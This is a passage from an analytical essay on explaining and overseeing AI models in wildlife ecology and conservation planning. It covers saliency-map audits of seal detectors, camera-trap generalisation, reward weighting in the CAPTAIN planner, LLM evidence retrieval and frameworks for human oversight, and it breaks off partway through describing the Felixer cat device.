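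*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the test pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a good method and a bad one may both highlight it. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence against a method, but the objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM's failure in the blocked-picture experiment, where the correct answer for the lower animal was known.

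### Audits of a seal detector and a whale model

Bent and colleagues want ecologists to make explanation a standard part of testing a model, and present two audits as examples. The larger audit covers harbour seals in 1,974 drone images from a single site in Glacier Bay National Park, Alaska. The team trained two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv9, which draw a box around each animal and give it a confidence score. Most of the numbers come from two earlier papers by the same group.

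Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, audited a Faster R-CNN detector on 76 test images, where it had a mean average precision of 0.95. They checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside the box that people had drawn around a seal. It did for 125 of 132 boxes with LayerCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), 122 with LIME and 92 with HiResCAM. Of the three methods, HiResCAM has the strongest support for its faithfulness to the model, although Draelos and Carin's proof covers simpler networks than this one. Its lower figure could mean that the detector sometimes relied on the seal's surroundings, which an auditor could miss by choosing the method with the most hits.

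LIME's high figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. It matches the result that Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026) report in *Det-LIME* for their version of LIME, adapted to detectors. On 75 seals where they could compare the two directly, the brightest point was inside the box 96% of the time with the adapted version and 25% with ordinary LIME. But the adapted version multiplies each patch's importance by its overlap with the detector's box, then gives more weight to pixels near the box's centre. A patch entirely outside the box gets zero, however much it affected the score, so many of the hits follow from the formula.

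The perturbation tests are more informative. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied them to YOLOv9 with generated scenery, while Zhou and colleagues used simpler edits on Faster R-CNN.

| Edit | Detector | How often the detection disappeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over the seal | Faster R-CNN | 97.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
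| Noise over the seal | Faster R-CNN | 80.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Blurred seal | Faster R-CNN | 21.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Seal replaced with ice or water | YOLOv9 | 36 of 44 images (81.8%) | Aghakishiyeva and colleagues |
| Seal replaced with a boat | YOLOv9 | 26 of 44 images (59.1%) | Aghakishiyeva and colleagues |
| Seal kept, background replaced | YOLOv9 | 42 of 660 images (6.4%) | Aghakishiyeva and colleagues |

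Both detectors used the seals themselves. Removing the animals would have made little difference if the detectors had relied mainly on ice. But three of the results need a closer look.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues report that detections that survived the removal of the seal had an average confidence of 0.108, down from 0.696. But they accepted only detections that scored at least 0.40, so the survivors' average can't be that low. The figure is probably an average over all 44 images, with zeros for the 36 where the detection disappeared. In that case, the eight survivors averaged about 0.59, and removing the seal lowered their scores only slightly. In those eight images, either the image generator left something that resembled a seal or the detector was using other cues.

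The generator produced a believable boat in only 20 of the 44 images, so the boat figure mixes successful and failed edits. YOLOv9 detected a seal in 10 of the 20 images with believable boats, which is a practical problem for anyone who counts seals in a bay with boat traffic.

The 6.4% background figure is an average over 15 settings, including offices and cities. Detections disappeared most often on beaches (31.8%), among rocks (18.2%) and in winter scenes (15.9%). Harbour seals rest in places like these, so the average probably understates how much a realistic change of scenery would affect detection.

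The audits also found that Faster R-CNN mistook several patches of black ice for seals, one with a confidence of 0.58, and wrongly reported dark shapes at the edges of images. Bent and colleagues attribute one black-ice error to the ice being curved like a seal's body. Zhou, Johnston and Bent attribute a black-ice error by the same detector to dark, high-contrast texture. The heatmaps are compatible with both explanations because they show where the important pixels were but not which of their properties influenced the detector. An auditor could find out which property mattered by lightening the ice and changing its shape in separate tests.

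The group proposes collecting more pictures of black ice, rocks and boats and retraining the detectors with them, but does not report doing so. It therefore remains untested whether the explanations led to a better detector. An easy test would be to compare the number of false seal detections in new images of black ice before and after retraining.

Bent and colleagues trained a model to outline the bodies and pectoral fins of minke, blue and humpback whales in drone images. LIME gave most of the importance to the whales, but some to disturbed water around one of them. A model that depends on disturbed water might miss a whale lying still. The model did miss a submerged whale and mistook an object at the edge of a frame for a whale, but it correctly ignored a boat. These findings come from four example images, so they point to problems worth testing but don't show how common those problems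 are.

### Camera traps in unfamiliar places

All the seal images came from one site, so even a perfect audit of them would show little about how the detectors perform in another fjord. Researchers have known for years about this problem with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras used for wildlife.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from 20 camera traps to test how well models work at locations absent from their training data. Performance at new locations was poor, especially for classifiers. A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times. If one camera mostly records coyotes, a classifier can label many of its pictures correctly by recognizing a fallen log in the background. This shortcut raises the classifier's score when it is tested on other pictures from the same camera, but it stops working when someone moves the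 camera.

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, and attributes this to species missing from the training data as well as to new backgrounds. A classifier with no label for pine martens will label a pine marten as something else, and the heatmap may still highlight the animal.

More recent models do better, but their accuracy varies by place. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports that a classifier for African tropical forests was right 89% of the time in the forest interior, 86% at the park's edge and 72% on riverbanks, so someone who monitors otters would need to ask for the riverbank figure.

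*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes another African model, which identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images from datasets it had not trained on. On a measure that combines precision and recall and averages them across species, it scored 0.991 on familiar data and 0.902 on unfamiliar data. However, the 0.991 came from pictures already cropped to the animal. When the full system had to find the animals in familiar images as well, it scored 0.916, and even that was probably too low because many of its apparent false positives were real animals that nobody had labelled. It is therefore hard to tell from these scores how much worse the model performs in new places.

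The model's accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland (89.4% to 91.3%), which the paper takes as a sign that it doesn't rely on the background of any one habitat. This is reasonable evidence, though replacing the backgrounds would be a more direct test.

SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, has some safeguards against errors in unfamiliar places. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that it uses a separate detector to find the animal first, filters its answers by geography and gives a broader group when it can't determine the species. These features should prevent some confident errors, but the broader labels make accuracy harder to define, since "deer family" is correct for a roe deer but useless to someone who needs to tell roe deer from muntjac. The same paper cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own images, which generally found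 low to moderate recall at the species level and concluded that most users would still need to review the results.

### Different reasons in different places

Species distribution models raise a different problem, because their inputs usually have familiar names such as rainfall, altitude or woodland cover. Ecologists often summarise these models by *global variable importance*, which ranks the inputs by how much they matter across the whole map. They can measure the importance of rainfall, for example, by shuffling its values among all the sites and seeing how much worse the predictions become. *Local variable importance* is how much each input contributed to the prediction for one place.

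A simple model of where barbastelle bats can live might classify a place as suitable if its mean July temperature is at least 14°C and at least 20% of it is woodland. If most of the map is warm lowland, woodland will probably come first in the global ranking of the model's inputs. But in a mountain valley where the July mean is below 14°C, temperature alone determines the prediction, so a manager who planted trees there because of the global ranking would not change it.

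According to Bent and colleagues, Ryo and colleagues (2021) found that opaque species distribution models can also rely on different factors in different locations, so ecologists shouldn't assume that a variable with high overall importance drives the prediction everywhere. Bent and colleagues also cite Fernandes and colleagues (2020), who found that distance to roads and cropland often mattered more than climate for certain plant families, and that the ranking of factors varied among groups of plants in the same region.

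A factor's importance to a model does not prove that it affects the species. A model might rely on roads because roads damage plants, or because botanists record more plants near places where they can park. A local explanation would highlight the road in both cases. Someone has to survey places far from roads to tell the two cases apart, and even then the map would not determine which places most deserve protection.

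### Interpretable models or tested ones?

These weaknesses feed into a dispute about whether people should rely on models that need a separate explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because otherwise people could use the explanation in place of the model.
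2. Where it differs, it can mislead someone who has a serious decision to make.
3. For many such decisions, an interpretable model can be about as accurate.
4. So people should use the interpretable model for those decisions.

The philosophers Alex John London and Maya Krishnan put less weight on explanation. London points out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't understand when trials show that the drugs work. Krishnan argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as finding errors or unfair treatment, and can often reach these goals in other ways. Combined and applied to wildlife, their case is:

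1. People can reasonably rely on something they don't understand if good tests show that it works.
2. Testing can achieve much of what people want from explanations.
3. The tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
4. So a well-tested opaque model can deserve more trust than a less accurate one that people understand.

The blocked-picture experiment supports Rudin's claim that explanations can fail to match what the model does. The claim applies less to perturbation tests, because they measure the model's response to an edited picture rather than trying to imitate the model. People can still misread that response, as the survivors in the seal-removal test show.

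Her claim about accuracy is more convincing for species distribution models than for photographs. With a dozen named variables, a team can fit an interpretable model and an opaque one, then compare them at sites that neither has used. If the results are close, the team has little reason to choose the opaque one. Photographs consist of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a biologist. Some models first predict features such as "curved body" or "flipper" and then use these to choose a label, but somebody must define and label the features and check that the "flipper" score responds to flippers.

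Camera traps, by contrast, give good support to the claim that testing can replace explanation, because researchers could discover that classifiers failed at new locations by trying them there. But such tests require labelled photographs from the new locations, whereas the boat edits exposed a likely source of false seal detections before anyone had collected photographs of boats.

The claim that the tests resemble real use is the first to fail where field validation is sparse. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for UK mammals, reports a false-negative rate of 0.17% overall but had only 33 unseen test examples of one class and 18 of another. Even if a model gets all 18 right, its true error rate $p$ could be fairly high. The largest value that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time satisfies:

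$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.15$$

Eighteen correct answers can't rule out an error rate of about 15%. This estimate assumes that the examples are independent and come from places like those where people will use the model. Eighteen pictures of the same animal walking past one camera would be much weaker evidence. The paper warns that good test results don't establish how well the model will work at a new site, with a new camera or in another season.

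Rudin's side has a real but limited advantage when validation data are sparse. A bat specialist who reads the barbastelle rules could object to the 14°C limit without running a new survey, while an error inside a neural network might go unnoticed. But for a little-studied species, the specialist may not know the right limit, so a clear rule can sound sensible and still be wrong, just as a plausible heatmap can.

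London's comparison with medicine also suggests a stricter standard than many wildlife projects meet. Doctors can rely on a poorly understood drug because others have already tested it on patients. The equivalent for the wolf cameras would be to test the classifier on several hundred labelled photographs from many cameras in the valley, including plenty of local dogs. If it got 10% of 500 independent photographs wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%. An agency that can't collect such a sample could still use the classifier to sort photographs, but a heatmap centred on the animal would be a poor reason to let a ranger shoot it.

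## Why environmental decisions stay unclear when the model is explained

Suppose the agency tests its wolf classifier properly, and the animal in the photograph really is a wolf. Whether the ranger should shoot it still depends on how many other wolves live in the valley, how many sheep they kill, and how much a wolf's life matters compared with a farmer's losses. At best, an explanation of the classifier covers how it labelled the photograph "wolf", and none of these other factors.

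When an action follows automatically from a model's output, explaining the model explains most of the decision. If a wind turbine stops whenever a detector's bat score passes 0.6, an explanation of the score covers most of why the turbine stopped, although somebody still chose the 0.6 threshold. Explaining a model accounts for much less of a government's decision about where to put a nature reserve, because that decision draws on patchy records, several models and a judgement about what most deserves protection.

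### Places nobody has searched

A map of species records partly reflects where people went to look. Records tend to cluster near roads and towns, and in wealthy countries with many museums, paid surveyors and volunteers. Elsewhere, there may be too little information even to judge whether a species is in danger. *An African perspective to biodiversity conservation in the twenty-first century* cites a global assessment of reptiles that found the most significant gaps in Central Africa.

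People also miss species in places they do visit, which ecologists call *imperfect detection*. If a species is present and each visit has probability $p$ of finding it, then $n$ independent visits all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose barbastelle bats live in two valleys, and a visit finds them 30% of the time. Surveyors visit the valley with a good road 20 times and the remote valley twice. Their chance of missing the bats is less than 0.1% in the valley with the road and 49% in the remote one.

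How much an empty result should lower our confidence that the bats are there depends on the number of visits. If $\psi$ is the probability that they are present before anyone looks, then:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no records}) = \frac{\psi(1-p)^n}{\psi(1-p)^n + (1-\psi)}$$

If the probability that a species is present starts at 50%, two visits without a sighting lower it to 33%, and 20 lower it to below 0.1%. With no visits, it stays at 50%. A database that stores only sightings has no entry for the species in any of these three cases.

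If developers treat places with no bat records as places with no bats, a species distribution model may rate remote valleys as unsuitable. An explanation can describe that model accurately without showing a planner whether bats are there. It would help more to record the visits that found no bats, and to repeat some visits so that ecologists can estimate $p$, the probability of detecting bats on a visit when they are present.

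Poorly recorded species can also drop out before the planning starts. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) used the planning platform CAPTAIN to choose areas of South America's Atlantic Forest for restoration. They started with records of 4,948 woody plant species, excluded 212 species with fewer than three records, and later excluded those whose distribution models performed badly. The final plans drew on 3,789 species, so more than a fifth of the original list had no direct influence on them. Excluding these species is a reasonable precaution, since a bad distribution map could lead people to spend money in the wrong place. But rare species often have few records, and an explanation of CAPTAIN's choices would not cover plants left out of its data.

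Errors in the records don't necessarily ruin a plan. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of CAPTAIN on simulated landscapes that changed over time. Plans based on repeated surveys, with the kind of errors that volunteers make, protected 24.9% more species than random choice did. Plans based on a single error-free survey at the start protected only 20% more, presumably because the survey went out of date. However, the simulated volunteers surveyed every part of the landscape each time, so the result is weak evidence about places that nobody visits.

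### Uncertainty lost between models

Planners rarely work with raw records. A classifier may identify the species, a distribution model may estimate where else it lives, and a third program may rank the places. At each step, someone can pass on the best guess without saying how uncertain it is.

A species distribution model might list 40 species for an upland valley, each with a 60% probability of being present, and 30 species for a lowland valley, each with a 95% probability. If the planner counts every species above 50% as present, the upland valley ranks higher, by 40 to 30. If the planner adds up the probabilities instead, the lowland valley ranks higher, by 28.5 to 24. The model and its explanation are the same in both cases, and the ranking differs only because the first method turns each probability into a yes or a no.

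Keeping the probabilities helps only if they are roughly right. If a classifier regularly labels noctules as serotines, the distribution model will map serotines in the wrong places, and the planner may protect those places. The later steps would not reveal the mistake.

Gonzalez and colleagues want monitoring programmes to use accredited methods that produce indicators with quantified uncertainty. One way to quantify uncertainty is to run the whole analysis many times with different plausible inputs. In the Atlantic Forest study, Silvestro and colleagues lacked data on the plants' growth rates, sensitivity to disturbance and, in some cases, extinction risk. They drew plausible values at random to fill the gaps and repeated the planning 30 times. The areas chosen in different runs overlapped by 94% when the aim was to store carbon, but by only 74% when the aim was to reduce extinction risk.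 When the team also added random errors to the carbon and cost estimates, the lowest overlap fell to 51%.

A map from a single run could mark an area as a firm priority when an equally defensible run would leave it out. The team ranked areas by how often the program selected them, which is more informative than a single map. But the repeated runs varied only some of the inputs, and the species maps apparently stayed the same, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the rankings show.

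### How one weight can reverse a ranking

Even perfect knowledge of where species live would not determine which place to protect. Imagine that an agency can afford only one of two sites. Site A has 40 species, one of them threatened. Site B has 15 species, six of them threatened. The agency gives each species 1 point and each threatened species $k$ points more:

$$S_A = 40 + k \qquad S_B = 15 + 6k$$

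The scores are equal when $40 + k = 15 + 6k$, which gives $k = 5$. At that value, one threatened species counts as much as six non-threatened species.

| Extra points for a threatened species ($k$) | Site A | Site B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 15 | A |
| 4 | 44 | 39 | A |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| 6 | 46 | 51 | B |
| 15 | 55 | 105 | B |

Even if the agency explained every species prediction correctly, people would still disagree about $k$. Ecologists can inform the choice by estimating how likely each species is to die out without protection, but they can't measure how much its loss would matter.

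The value of $k$ also determines which data errors would change the decision. Suppose one of site B's threatened species turns out to be a misidentified common one. Site B's score becomes $15 + 5k$, and the ranking now flips at $k = 6.25$. An agency that uses $k = 6$ would switch from site B to site A, while one that uses $k = 15$ would still choose site B. Calculating where the ranking flips can therefore help an agency decide whether another survey is worth the money.

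Real planning programs contain similar numbers. *Artificial Intelligence in Aquatic Biodiversity Research* notes that these programs' results are still sensitive to subjective inputs such as weights, goals and assumptions about cost. In the Atlantic Forest study, Silvestro and colleagues gave each species a weight that rises with its extinction risk: 1 for Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered. Restoring areas that hold 30% of a Critically Endangered species' population adds 0.1587 to the program's score, compared with 0.0025 for a Least Concern species.

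If all the threatened species in the example were Vulnerable, these weights would correspond to $k = 15$, and site B would easily rank first. The comparison is approximate because CAPTAIN scores the share of a population inside restored areas, not just whether a species is present. The team points out that other conservation measures also give more weight to species at higher risk. This supports raising the weight with the risk, but it doesn't show that the highest weight should be 64 rather than 20.

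### How CAPTAIN turns an objective into a plan

CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a *reward* and adjusts itself to score higher. The 2022 version by Silvestro and colleagues learns to choose protected areas roughly as follows:

1. The program simulates a landscape divided into units, with thousands of plants or animals, a changing climate and growing human disturbance.
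2. It describes each unit with a few numbers, such as how many of its species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare and how much of the remaining budget the unit would cost.
3. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability of protecting each unit. The program picks a unit that it can afford, and human disturbance there drops to a low level.
4. Species spread, decline or die out, and the program chooses again until the simulation ends.
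5. The program calculates the reward, for example the number of species that survived, and adjusts the network to make choices with high rewards more likely.

Once the network has been trained on many simulations, planners can give it data about real places. Counting species that have no protection elsewhere helps the network avoid choosing ten species-rich sites that all contain the same species.

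CAPTAIN's plan depends heavily on what its reward measures. When the reward measured species survival, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species than random choice. When it measured the species' commercial value, such as timber prices, species losses were only 10.9% lower than with random choice. When it measured the total area protected, CAPTAIN bought the cheapest land, protecting 27.6% more units than random choice but losing 13.6% more species. A government that wants to announce a large protected area could get this result even when the software works as intended.

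The network in the Atlantic Forest version is tiny. It takes 16 numbers for each area and passes them through two hidden layers of three and two nodes. Someone could print all its internal numbers on a page and work out why it ranked one area above another. They could not work out from that page why extinction risk should count more than carbon, because people decided that before training began.

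### The comparison with Marxan

Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning program. Marxan usually starts with targets, such as protecting 10% of every species' range, and looks for a low-cost set of places that meets them. According to *Multi-scale multi-level marine spatial planning*, it adds the cost of the chosen places to a penalty for each missed target and searches for a low total. It uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes and, early on, accepts some that raise the total so that the search doesn't get stuck.

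Marxan also depends on human judgement. *Development by Design in Colombia* warns that its results are sensitive to settings that users choose, including one that favours compact reserves over scattered ones, and that Marxan works well only if experts review and revise the plan.

In 250 simulations where both programs had the same budget and chose all the areas at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64%, and species losses were 9.2% lower on average. When both programs added one area at a time and CAPTAIN received new survey data at every step, it did better in 77.2%, with losses 18.5% lower.

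The team also used real data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget covered at most 10% of the land, and the target was to protect at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of its runs, and Marxan did so in no more than 2%. The difference looks so large partly because a run fails if it misses the target for even one species. CAPTAIN still had a clear advantage for the typical species, which had 22% of its range protected under CAPTAIN and 14% under Marxan.

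These results are good evidence that CAPTAIN can pursue a stated objective well, but its own developers ran the comparison. They also generated the simulated landscapes with the simulator they had used to train CAPTAIN, which probably helped it. Independent teams could test both programs on other real datasets, with Marxan specialists choosing Marxan's settings, though even a clear win for CAPTAIN would not show that its objective was the right one.

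### Carbon, species and local preferences

In the Atlantic Forest study, planners can combine several objectives in a reward that is a weighted sum of carbon storage, reduced extinction risk and low cost. Silvestro and colleagues used CAPTAIN to plan the restoration of about 30% of the region with different weights and compared the plans.

| Plan | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species found only outside the restored areas |
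|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69.3–70.0 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and species equally | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 |
| Species only | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 |

All three plans also took cost into account. The carbon plan and the species plan shared only 34.5% of their areas. Two random plans of this size would share about 30%, so the carbon plan is almost no help in deciding where to restore forest for threatened plants.

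The exact weights don't always matter this much. In the team's simulations, extinction risk fell for 30% of species when the reward included only carbon and cost. When the team moved a fifth of the carbon weight to extinction risk, that share rose above 70%, and increasing the extinction weight further made little difference. People who disagree about the exact weight might therefore accept the same plan, if they agree that extinction should count for something. Planners can find out whether they would by publishing plans for a range of weights.

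*Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, proposes adding local people's preferences to the reward. Residents could compare alternative plans, mark places on a map or answer surveys. The program would convert their answers into numbers, and a weight, $\alpha$, would determine how much these count relative to the biological targets.

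Residents often disagree with one another, so the program also needs a rule for combining their preferences. Suppose three groups rate one plan 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another plan 5, 5 and 5. The first plan has the higher average, but the preprint proposes choosing the plan whose lowest rating is highest, which would be the second. This rule protects small groups from a majority, but it lets one very dissatisfied group outweigh everyone else.

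The preprint rightly treats this as a problem of social choice rather than engineering. Somebody still has to set $\alpha$, decide which groups count as separate and choose the rule. A further question is whether a number can represent what a sacred place means to a community. The proposal has no field results yet. Its developers would first test the software with language models playing residents, though they say this must never replace talking to the residents themselves.

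### Language models and missing evidence

Planners also need to know whether an action such as building a toad tunnel is likely to work. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can summarise the research in seconds, but Ammar and colleagues warn of "persuasive but misleading syntheses" that obscure uncertainty and make it less clear who is accountable.

In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models with six experts from Conservation Evidence, a University of Cambridge project that summarises studies of conservation actions. The researchers used a separate run of one of the models to write multiple-choice questions from the project's database, and two reviewers selected 45 clear ones. The experts could search the database, while a search system retrieved two documents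 per question for the models.

The two best models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. The experts averaged 94.8%, and the weakest model got 86.7%. The top models' scores were not statistically significantly different from the experts'. With only 45 questions, a model that gets 44 right could plausibly have a true accuracy of 88%.

The search system also mattered. It found the right document for 71.1% of the questions when it matched keywords, 80.0% when it matched meanings and 88.9% when it did both. The experts found it for 87.8%. On a larger set of 1,867 questions that nobody had checked individually, GPT-4o scored 69.8% without documents and 90.2% with the combined search. Someone who asks the same questions of a chatbot that can't access the database should therefore expect many more mistakes, and the wrong answers will probably be written just as fluently.

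GPT-4o answered 44 of the 45 selected questions correctly, but the combined search found the right document for only 40, so at least four correct answers came without the document the question was based on. Iyer and colleagues think this is because the database's summaries overlap. That is plausible, but such answers are harder for a reader to check.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The more important limitation is that every exam question had an answer in the database. Conservation Evidence lists 3,890 actions, but only 2,250 have a study that tests them, and the exam left out the other 1,640. If someone asks whether one of these works, the correct response is that the database has no evidence. A model could score very well on the exam and still invent a benefit for an untested action. Researchers could check for this by including untested actions, asking for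 written answers and counting how many correctly report no evidence.

### False citations and environmental assessments

An environmental impact assessment describes the likely effects of a project such as a mine or a road. Officials use it to decide whether to allow the project, so missing evidence can have serious consequences. South African conservation researchers writing in Stuff call chatbots "a tempting shortcut" for producing these assessments. They point out that AI can only read digitised information, while an ecologist who talks to local people may learn that farmers plan to expand into the area. They also worry that a chatbot might recommend planting trees without considering ecosystems such as savannah grassland.

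Confirmed errors in other documents show how false citations could get into an assessment. Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) describes a paper in *Environment and Planning E*. According to an editor, the original manuscript had correct references. One author then introduced errors by using ChatGPT to insert the citations and reference list, without telling the author who submitted the paper. The editor said that none of the incorrect references were made up.

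Rest of World reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publication because it cited fake research. The responsible minister said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. These cases show that invented sources can reach an official document, and that AI can damage references that were correct to begin with. Neither document was an environmental assessment, so the cases don't show how common the problem is in such assessments.

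Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false citations, which can be looked up. An assessment might cite ten real studies accurately but leave out the one that found harm, or fail to mention that all ten took place on another continent. The researchers writing in Stuff want people to disclose their prompt history. A reviewer could then at least see whether anyone asked about harm or missing evidence, but would still need to search the literature independently.

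### Are human planners any clearer?

One objection is that people don't explain their decisions well either. A minister who chooses a reserve may have reasons she never states, and her public account can be plausible but unfaithful, like a bad heatmap. For example, the human-feedback preprint by Silvestro and colleagues notes that colonial conservation often served elite hunting and recreation, and that governments created some early protected areas by forcing communities off their land. The 2022 paper by Silvestro and colleagues describes political pressure to protect land nobody wants for farming or mining, which avoids conflict but may do little for wildlife.

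The objection is right that software did not create these value choices. It is also unfair to demand a complete explanation from a program and accept a vague sentence from a minister. But when the objective is written down, other people can recalculate the result. If the agency publishes $k = 15$, a resident who thinks $k$ should be 3 can find out that this would favour site A. The two sides can then argue about how much threatened species should count, instead of spending months on a species list that they both accept. Anyone can also check whether the agency used the same $k$ for the next pair of sites.

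People can misuse a written objective. An official who already wants site B could try different values of $k$ until site B wins, then present the result as scientific. Agencies can make this harder by setting the weights before anyone sees the map and publishing the results for other weights too. They should also list what the score leaves out. In the Atlantic Forest study, Silvestro and colleagues say that final decisions also depend on the support of Indigenous and local communities, political commitments and the supply of seedlings, none of which are in the reward.

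For this reason, an agency shouldn't have to follow the score every time. It might publish $k = 15$ and still protect site A because the owner of site B refuses to sell. If the agency records that reason next to the score, residents can check whether the owner really refused.

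## What makes human oversight meaningful

An agency that sometimes overrides a score needs a person who notices when to do so and has the authority to act. Most projects can name such a person, but it is harder to tell whether that person could have changed the outcome, especially when a machine acts by itself. The Felixer, an Australian device that identifies feral cats and sprays them with poison, is a good test case because researchers have published its errors in several habitats.

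### Who does the overseeing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job, so a ranger who happens to glance at the wolf photographs isn't overseeing the cameras. Under this definition, effectiveness also depends on results, so oversight is ineffective if a ranger opens every wolf alert but always arrives too late to prevent a wrongful shooting.

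Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. A ranger looks at the photograph, recognises a dog and cancels the alert.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns over weeks or months. An analyst discovers that the classifier labels one local dog in ten as a wolf, and retrains it or raises the threshold.
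- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A licensing officer finds that the agency never tested the cameras on dogs, and suspends its permit.

The layers have to communicate. The ranger can't retrain the classifier, and the analyst won't learn about the dogs unless the ranger reports them.

Within any layer, people can have quite different amounts of control. The easiest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person falls asleep. If a ranger must approve each shot (often called a "human in the loop"), the machine doesn't fire. If the machine acts unless the ranger stops it (a "human on the loop"), it fires. A third person may have set the rules, such as the threshold or the places where the machine may operate. Those rules apply whether or not that person is awake, and they may prevent a mistaken shot.

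Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often hides which of these jobs a person has. They want anyone who uses the phrase to specify what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim.

Requiring a person to approve every action can give less control than it appears to. A ranger with 300 alerts a night may approve them almost automatically, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A manager who bans shooting within a kilometre of any farm could prevent more mistakes without reviewing any photographs. But under Gaube and colleagues' definition, the manager must also follow the results and be able to change the rule.

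### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions that an overseer must meet. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them:

- *Causal power*: the person has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
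- *Self-control*: the person is in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person is motivated to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues treat each of the four conditions as necessary and all four together as sufficient. A well-informed, conscientious ranger who can't cancel a shot is therefore not an effective overseer, and neither is one who has a stop button but can't see the photograph.

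An organisation can undermine the last two conditions by how it designs the work. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but they suggest that motivation depends on the design of the work as well as on hiring conscientious people.

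### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven discuss machines such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, which may act when nobody can intervene. They give two conditions for such a machine to still be under human control.

*Tracking* means the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Suppose an agency wants to shoot only wolves that kill sheep. A system that responds to every wolf doesn't track this reason, even if it never mistakes a dog for a wolf.

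*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in the machine's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others could justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The two accounts disagree about whether somebody must be able to step in. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person without causal power can't be an effective overseer. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a machine that responds to the right reasons could be under meaningful control with nobody watching, as long as someone can properly answer for it. Conversely, an alert ranger with a reliable stop button could effectively oversee a system by cancelling its mistakes, even if the system tracks the agency's reasons too badly to be under meaningful control.

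The tracing condition and the account by Sterz and colleagues also treat motives differently. A manager who understands that she would be responsible if a dog died, but doesn't much care, could satisfy the tracing condition while lacking the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require.

The gap is narrower if overseers can exercise causal power at other times. Faas and colleagues point out that oversight can take place during a system's design or at a later inspection, as well as while it runs. Someone who can redesign or withdraw a machine has causal power over its future actions, but not over the one it has just taken.

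### How a Felixer decides

A Felixer is a solar-powered box that people place beside a track, fence or creek where cats are likely to walk. When it classifies a passing animal as a target, it sprays the animal's side with gel containing the poison 1080, which a cat then swallows while grooming. Conservation agencies want such a device because cats kill 2.5 billion native animals a year in Australia, according to an estimate cited in *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025).

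Models without AI use four LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser beams. The sensors form a diamond. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the tests that an animal must pass before the device fires:

1. It crosses two activation beams simultaneously, at about the same distance from the device.
2. It doesn't cross the top beam, which would mean that it is too tall.
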